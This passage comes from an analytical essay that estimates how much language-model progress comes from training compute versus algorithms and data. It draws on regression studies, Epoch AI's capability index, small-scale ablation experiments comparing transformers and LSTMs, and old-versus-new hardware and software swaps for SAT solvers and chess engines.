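In the first pair, compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. The gain predicted from this growth alone is larger than the whole observed gain, because GPT-4.5 scored below the regression's prediction. On a log scale, compute accounts for 81 per cent of the combined growth from the 5,000-fold increase in compute and the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

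Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent of that of GPT-4.5. These figures divide each model's level of performance, not the improvement between the two models, so they mean little unless the starting point is given. Starting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces both figures, while starting from 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 per cent. Compute's share is larger for GPT-4.5 in either case.

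In the second pair, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly. Better methods made up for the lost compute and account for all of the improvement. Shared progress contributes the same 0.7 in both columns, so the two pairs don't imply different speeds of algorithmic progress. The pairs differ because developers at the frontier used better methods and far more compute, whereas the second pair was chosen because compute fell.

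Epoch AI points out that laboratories with little compute can stay close to rivals with more by using it more efficiently. But a rapid fall in the compute needed to match last year's abilities doesn't show how far the frontier would move if nobody got more compute.

Some ways of saving compute work only for developers who are catching up. Distillation, for example, needs a larger model to learn from. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Nvidia made another distilled model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had trained on 8 trillion tokens, then retraining what was left to imitate the original. By the 6ND rule, the original took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times the compute of Flan-UL2. The 50-fold saving is therefore available only to a company that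 already has the larger model.

Picking the smallest adequate model also selects for luck. Even after the regression accounts for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. If efficiency were log-normally distributed with that spread, the best of 100 models would typically need about a quarter of the compute of the best of ten. The lowest compute needed would therefore fall as developers released more models, even if methods did not improve. This may partly explain why the saving grows from 50-fold to about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues include small developers.

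### GPT-4.5's training compute

The 5,000-fold growth depends on a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is almost certainly too high. It is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI hasn't published the true number, but Epoch AI estimates that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only about a third of the study's figure.

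For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on total parameter counts that Alan Thompson, who runs the LifeArchitect website, estimated partly from benchmark performance. Using these estimates to explain benchmark performance is somewhat circular, although his estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 matched the number the head of xAI later disclosed. A more serious problem is that many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. N in the 6ND rule should include only those parameters. Counting every parameter can overstate compute many times over, and this probably happened with GPT-4.5.

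The next table recalculates compute's share of the frontier improvement using different figures for GPT-4.5. It keeps the original regression's coefficients, which would change somewhat if the data were corrected.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's part of the gain in log-odds | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 115% | 81% |
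| Chips and time, high | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 670-fold | 88% | 76% |
| Chips and time, low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 150-fold | 67% | 71% |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 76-fold | 58% | 68% |

The last row uses a figure from Epoch AI's list of large models. Epoch AI estimated it from the compute other models needed to reach similar scores, so it cannot show that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient. The hardware evidence deserves more weight. Compute is still the largest factor based on that evidence, but it no longer accounts for more than 100% of the improvement.

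Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without closed models, whose compute estimates are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, and they again found that compute was the main driver of frontier progress. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives if all of its 671 billion parameters process every token. Epoch AI reports that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The two companies' chips do arithmetic at about the same speed, and Epoch AI puts the Meta model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so DeepSeek-V3 must have used about 3 × 10²⁴. That is only four times as much as Llama 2 70B used, and a fourfold increase would explain about a quarter of the difference in log-odds between the two models.

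Starting from Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the growth of compute. It was the top scorer in the study's data for the first period, but it was not the best model available. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 25 times as much compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew between 6-fold and 27-fold, based on the hardware figures.

### The slope for large models

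Mertens and colleagues assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same 0.789 to the log-odds at every scale. When they split the 122 models from major developers into two halves, a tenfold increase added 1.10 in the half with less compute and 0.47 in the half with more. The lower slope is more relevant to the frontier. In the regression for that half, shared progress was worth a 51-fold increase in compute, or about 11-fold a year, instead of 7.5-fold in total. Compute would then account for 68 per cent of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, even with the excessive figure for GPT-4.5.

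Part of the drop in the slope may be an artefact. If the study overstates the compute of its largest closed models, their scores will look low for their compute and flatten the line. The slope would also be lower if the last questions on the test are unusually hard or have faulty answers, or if better methods matter more at this scale. With only 61 models in each half, the sample is too small to distinguish these explanations.

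The three periods are also too broad to show how progress unfolded. The estimated effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, which, taken literally, would mean that shared methods improved almost eightfold in about a year and then stopped improving. A change in the mix of models on the leaderboard is a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues tried quarterly effects and a smooth monthly trend, but neither changed the division of variation or the developer effects much.

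They also tested whether compute became more useful over time, as it would if new algorithms helped large models most. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was well within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the test could easily have missed it.

The main slope is also uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 1.2. With the period effect unchanged, the gain from shared progress would range from 47-fold at the low end of that interval to 4-fold at the high end.

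On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was wider. Compute was still the main factor at the frontier. It accounted for 75 per cent of the early top model's performance and 73 per cent of the later one's.

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it has no figures for their inference compute. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a later example of this weaker dependence. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and very likely used less training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into reinforcement learning and other post-training.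 The models trained with the most compute were often not the best, and Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

A single exam covers only part of what models can do. Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is similar to one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers:

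score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is again the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α together to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, provided other models' scores link their benchmarks.

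The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande serves as the reference benchmark, with its difficulty set to 0 and its α set to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula contains no dates or training compute, so any relation between capability and compute comes from the scores.

Reducing a model to one number hides differences. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall ECI score, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

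To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues used the relation

C = k·ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Instead of estimating k from all models at once, they used the first three generations of Meta's Llama models for which they had enough data. Within a generation, Meta used much the same methods at different sizes, so compute varies while b stays roughly fixed. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

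They also report that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, a pace that has increased since 2024. Better algorithms and data contributed about 0.30 of this, or 54 per cent, and compute contributed the other 46 per cent. But the contribution of algorithms and data could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18 to 91 per cent of the total, depending on which Llama generation is used to set k.

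This near-even split differs from the 81 per cent log share for compute in the study of 809 models, mostly because compute grew so quickly in that study. Its 5,000-fold increase between July 2023 and February 2025 is about 200-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the 3.5-fold yearly gain from shared progress would give compute a log share of 56 per cent, and the sixfold gain estimated from the combined scale would give it 47 per cent.

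The share of the gain that compute explains varies widely from one OpenAI model to the next. With a k of 0.168 and the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5, compute explains between 61 and slightly over 100 per cent of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It explains none of the slightly larger gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### Tracing the cheapest models

The estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year comes from an online analysis of models released in 2023–2025, which measured algorithmic progress without fitting a curve to compute. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analyst found the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach the score fell. The median rate was 16-fold and a weighted average was 57-fold.

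Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and warns that each line has only a few points. For one score, the estimated fall was about 30,000-fold a year. Without that score, the weighted average would drop from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

That line begins with Grok-3, which xAI trained with about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms did not improve 14-fold in a week, so either Anthropic was already more efficient or the estimates are wrong. Fitting a line through both models counts that difference between companies as progress over time. Removing Grok-3 does not solve the problem for this score, because the remaining points also give a very steep line.

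*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks its main result with a similar exercise. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. Ho and colleagues considered this less reliable than their main method. The online analyst objected that the main method estimates k from only 12 Llama models. That criticism is fair, but tracing tends to select models that scored well by luck or whose compute was underestimated.

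### Two models with the same compute

Epoch AI also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth of the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train a larger sister model. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that is also about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

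The newer model does far better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI converted the difference into compute using the rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This gives a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or between 40-fold and 4,000-fold over about five years.

Matching the training compute means a larger training run cannot explain the difference in scores. But converting that difference into compute still depends on a curve relating the two, and later models on that curve also had better methods. The curve therefore overstates the benefit of compute, which makes the estimated gain from methods too small. The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers and GPT-3 was not trained to do so. If larger models helped produce gpt-oss-20b's training data, the comparison leaves out their compute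 as well.

### Why the yearly rates differ

The estimates, expressed as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance, are:

| Estimate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | about 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Same, models with the best algorithms for their date | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Same, with k estimated from all models | 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold |
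| Same, simple regression on compute and date | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
| Same, tracing the cheapest models | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| Online analysis, tracing the cheapest models | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | 2-fold to 5-fold |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from k, the assumed effect of compute on scores. If k is small, it would take a huge increase in compute alone to match a given rise in scores, so algorithms appear to improve very fast. The second generation of Llama models gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. Estimating k from all models raises it to 0.22, because models with more compute also tended to be newer and had better methods. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore probably too low.

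The choice of models matters nearly as much. A regression on all models measures average progress, whereas tracing uses only the few that need the least compute, so its results also reflect distillation, tuning to benchmarks and underestimates of training compute. Removing distilled models changed the main result on the combined scale surprisingly little, from about fivefold to sixfold. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the sample.

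The sixfold estimate is the most relevant to what moved the frontier, because it follows the most capable models and measures the effect of compute using models built with similar methods. The tracing estimates are more useful for judging how soon a developer with less compute can catch up. Neither kind can show what an old method would have achieved with today's compute.

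## Training experiments with old and new algorithms

Researchers can estimate what an old method would achieve with today's compute by training old and new designs on a small scale and extrapolating the results to larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues did this to account for Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, and traced most of what they could explain to two changes. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, so their conclusions depend heavily on how far the results can be extrapolated.

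### Removing one improvement at a time

In one study, researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, a test known as an ablation, and measured how much more compute it took to train the model to a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
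| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes, which mark where a token stands by rotating its vector, in place of the original ones | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference from the modern version, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. Between an LSTM and the modern transformer, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. The measured figures come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, respectively, so the size of the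 shortfall is uncertain, especially for the four later changes.

An ablation measures what each component adds to a system that already contains all the others. If two components work well only together, removing either one loses most of their combined benefit, and multiplying the results counts that loss twice. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

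Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked in the opposite direction and added changes to a plain version of GPT-2. They call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale. They tested two model sizes:

| Change | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
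|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. FlashAttention rearranges this calculation to suit a chip's memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but did not reduce the number of operations. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the calculation.

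Here the separate gains nearly multiply. For the smaller model, their product is 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. But the combined value of these "independent" gains roughly halved when the model doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the larger model needs to finish training. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that these changes help equally at every scale.

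The figures for the "dependent" group are inconsistent. At the larger size, both kinds of attention finished with a lower loss than the plain model. By the paper's definition, their gains should be above 1, but the table lists gains that are not, so either the losses or the gains are wrong. Sanderson and colleagues did not test the transformer itself or mixtures of experts. They classified both as compute-dependent from published results.

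### A gap that widens with scale

At the scale of the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold, even after including estimates from other research for mixtures of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). They therefore looked for improvements whose value grows with compute.

They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each design. They then fitted

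L = 1.9 + a·C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and a and α are constants for each design. A larger α means that extra compute brings a faster improvement:

| Design | α | Extra compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |

The transformer's advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. With the compute typical of 2017, the gap is about 77-fold. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4.

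Neither the later improvements to the transformer nor the choice between AdamW and gradient descent changed the slope much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these improvements as scale-independent. But the small difference between slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the later improvements' value if it persisted over another millionfold increase in scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching to the newer advice makes almost no difference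 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ and about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴.

This calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice exactly, but at least one, OpenAI, did not. For GPT-3's compute, the advice was to use about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. According to the same formula, this choice wasted a factor of about 3 in compute, whereas following the advice would have wasted a factor of about 11.

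### The gain at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Frontier models used much more. The gains, measured against an LSTM, are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with the older balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
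| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The scale-independent factor of 2.6 is roughly the product of 1.33, from the retro comparison, and an assumed 2 for mixtures of experts. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the fitted slopes could explain the difference.

Mixtures of experts may account for some of it too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of these models grows with compute. The studies disagree on its size, with a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP in one and a 20-fold advantage at only 10²⁰ in the other. With the 7-fold figure, the total would be about 11,800. But even a total close to 22,000 would not confirm the reconstruction, since Whitfill's criticism implies that the 22,000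 may itself be far too high.

### What scale dependence does to compute's share

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of algorithms gives only about a 20-fold gain. The remaining factor of 168 requires both better algorithms and more compute. On a logarithmic scale, it makes up 63 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain. Because it is an interaction, the shares assigned to algorithms and compute depend on which is counted first. The 63 per cent is less than the 88 per cent that the two scale-dependent changes contribute, because the transformer was already better than the LSTM at small scale.

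If compute grew from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP while developers moved from LSTMs to the methods of 2023, progress would be 4.4 billion-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match the final result. The split between compute and algorithms depends on which is counted first. Counting compute first attributes a factor of 1.3 million to compute and 3,360 to algorithms, while counting algorithms first attributes a factor of 20 to algorithms and about 220 million to compute.

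| How the joint gain is treated | Compute's share in logarithms |
|---|---|
| All of it goes to algorithms | 63% |
| Split evenly (Shapley value) | 75% |
| All of it goes to compute | 87% |

Compute's log share in Ho and colleagues' study was 58 per cent, which is 17 percentage points below 75 per cent. Five of those points come from the smaller total gain, and the other 12 come from splitting the joint gain.

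A time trend attributes the whole joint gain to algorithms, because the transformer's growing lead and a stream of new ideas could produce the same trend. That was the objection to the eight-month estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### Growth that depends on the reference

In an extreme example, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm, with training compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. Measured against an LSTM, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's lead grows slightly faster than the cube root of compute, and the cube root of 4.1 is 1.6. Measured against an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

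Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much compute a developer saves by using the newer design instead of LSTMs. The second is more useful for predicting next year's progress, because no frontier developer still has LSTMs to replace. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without its reference algorithm.

A researcher can limit the problem by updating the reference often. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably do this already, because they compare each new model with a recent one. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company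 could use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

On a log scale, only about a quarter of the 3.3-fold gain depends on the extra compute, compared with 63 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct over about a decade. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would shrink the distortion further. If he is right, the companies' internal figures are a better guide to progress at fixed compute than a trend measured from 2012. But companies don't publish the comparisons that would settle whether this is so, and the numbers in the example are illustrative.

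Updating the reference also allows us to divide past progress between algorithms and compute by counting each algorithm's value when developers adopted it and treating any later growth in its lead as compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the algorithmic gains are about 77-fold for the transformer, 3.7-fold for rebalancing and 2-fold for mixtures of experts, which multiply to 570-fold. On a log scale, compute's share of progress would then be about 71 per cent.

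### How far the curves reach

All the training runs used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The extrapolation is longer for LSTMs. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM curve only to results above 10¹⁶ FLOP. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the methods of 2023, so a curve measured over about one order of magnitude has to hold for more than eight beyond that.

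Small errors in the slope therefore become large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between the two designs by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gave a central estimate of 6,930-fold, about twice the current one. Compute's share varies much less. Across the range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, its Shapley value in the example above stays between about 73 and 77 per cent, because a larger gain from algorithms also means a larger joint gain, half of which goes to compute.

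The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The transformers became deeper as they grew, but every LSTM in the main comparison had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size. The reported settings also imply that about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters were in the table that represents the vocabulary, which left little more than a million for the recurrent network. Such models may not show how a very large LSTM would scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings could improve the LSTMs' curve, just as later work narrowed the apparent gap between Adam and gradient descent.

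Sanderson and colleagues compared the first transformers with the best rival translation systems of 2017 and estimated a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is below the 77-fold gain that the fitted curves give for 2017, although the task and the rival designs were different. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well but not its size at the frontier, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far when it calls the evidence conclusive.

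### Algorithms made for growing compute

The experiments may also be a poor guide to a world with fixed compute, even if they are right about the past. In the capped model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability is min(A, T)·T, so it cannot rise above T² without more training compute (T). But past algorithms may have favoured large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing, and the paper's appendix adds that researchers could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories partly do today.

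The experimenters' choice of algorithms leaves this possibility open. According to Epoch AI, Sanderson and colleagues picked changes that appeared repeatedly across families of models, because those seemed most likely to be real improvements. Gundlach and colleagues likewise tested components that modern transformers use. A method that worked very well at 10¹⁶ FLOP but poorly at 10²² would probably have fallen out of use, so neither experiment would have included it. The 20-fold figure at small scale therefore describes how much small models gained from the algorithms that stayed in use, which may be less than researchers could have achieved by working on small models directly.

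Epoch AI doubts that many such methods remain to be found, because researchers would probably have found them already. That objection is weaker if few researchers with large budgets were looking.

### Better text or better designs

Gundlach and colleagues did not change the training data in any of their experiments. The main alternative to scale dependence as an explanation for rapid gains is Beren Millidge's argument that most "algorithmic progress" is data progress. Epoch AI considers both explanations important, but notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than algorithms that need scale.

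Progress on small models also looks faster when improvements in data and engineering are included. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The old and new models were all transformers, so none of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Some of it probably came from keeping chips busier, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out because they count operations rather than time.

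Karpathy's nanochat, a small public training program, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, but they show how much of the saving better data could plausibly explain.

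Two researchers ran a direct test in September 2026. They took one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text, from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They then trained models on the combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

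Newer data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and newer model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. In units of compute, however, the gains overlap. They multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination of data and recipe, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain in logarithms when counted first and 52 per cent when counted last. The average of these shares, known as the Shapley value, is 72 per cent.

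This is good evidence that data is important in small models, at least on these tests. The benchmarks resemble the educational text that newer filters tend to keep, and different data might have produced better results on a programming test. The researchers also used only one recipe and one dataset to represent each year, and tuned few settings.

The result may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from learning only the best text, whereas a large model can absorb more and may run short of text if developers filter heavily. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful at high compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP found a 10-fold gain from the dataset it introduced, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. For newer model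 recipes, small experiments may instead understate the gains, because several of the changes keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) also suggests that algorithms are becoming more important. It attributes progress in 2022–2024 largely to scaling up models and data, but points to algorithmic advances by mid-2025, including working reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters. Even here, data and algorithms are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning began to work only once earlier training had made models good enough to succeed at some of the tasks.

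If data gains hold at every scale, less of past progress depended on growing compute than Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest. Adding a constant 12-fold gain from data to their reconstruction would raise the total gain to about 40,000-fold and the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 240-fold. The share that depends on scaling would fall from 63 to 48 per cent, or to 56 per cent with a 3-fold gain from data. If data filtering instead loses its value in large models, both assumed data gains are too high at 2023 scale, and more of the gain from data is limited to small models.

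## Hardware and software swaps in other fields, and why shares differ

Nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a modern language model, so researchers have to extrapolate from small experiments. In fields where a program runs on a single computer, they can run the old program on a new machine and the new program on an old one. These swaps directly measure the two combinations that other studies estimate with a formula. Algorithms tend to account for about half of the progress or somewhat more in these tests, mainly because computing power grew much more slowly in these fields than in AI.

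### Old and new logic solvers

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, gave three old solvers and three new ones the same 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for each problem. They ran all six on a computer with a 1999 Pentium III chip and again on a 2019 server. The table shows the average number of problems that each group solved:

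| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. If we count a problem as solved when any of a group's three solvers finishes it, both combinations solve 124.

The new computer alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. The interaction therefore accounts for about 70 problems, or half of the gain. Hardware gets 20 per cent of the credit if counted first and 70 per cent if counted last. Its Shapley value is 45 per cent, which leaves 55 per cent for algorithms.

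Some of this interaction may come from the choice of problems. Many are of medium difficulty, so a large enough speed-up brings a lot of them within the time limit at once. But the interaction remains when the results are converted to log-odds. If the two gains added up on that scale, the new solvers would have solved about 124 problems on the new computer; they actually solved 191.

Developers had probably also tuned the new solvers to new machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer, the most of any solver, but 77 on the old one, the fewest of the three new solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved only three more problems on the new computer (76) than on the old one (73).

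The result also depends on the choice of old solvers. Fichte and colleagues chose ones that already learned from failed guesses, a technique that transformed the field in the late 1990s. SATO, a solver from 2000 that they tested but left out, solved 15 problems on the old computer and 19 on the new one. If SATO alone represented the old software, the share for algorithms would rise from 55 to 71 per cent. But they tested only solvers that use a single processor core, which leaves out much of what a modern chip can do.

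### Chess engines

The online post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software's log share is 62 per cent.

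Hardware seems to account for 23 to 33 per cent of the progress, not the 30 to 50 per cent given in the post. Running the old version on hardware eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points. The post divides this by the new version's lead, which is 379 points on one public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Those leads were measured on equal hardware, so they reflect software alone. The 189 points should instead be divided by the total progress, which is the lead plus the 189 points.

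Even the corrected figures come from very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. The 2021 version also judges positions with a small neural network. The comparison ignores the compute that developers used to train that network, so, as with distillation, some of the gain credited to software came from compute.

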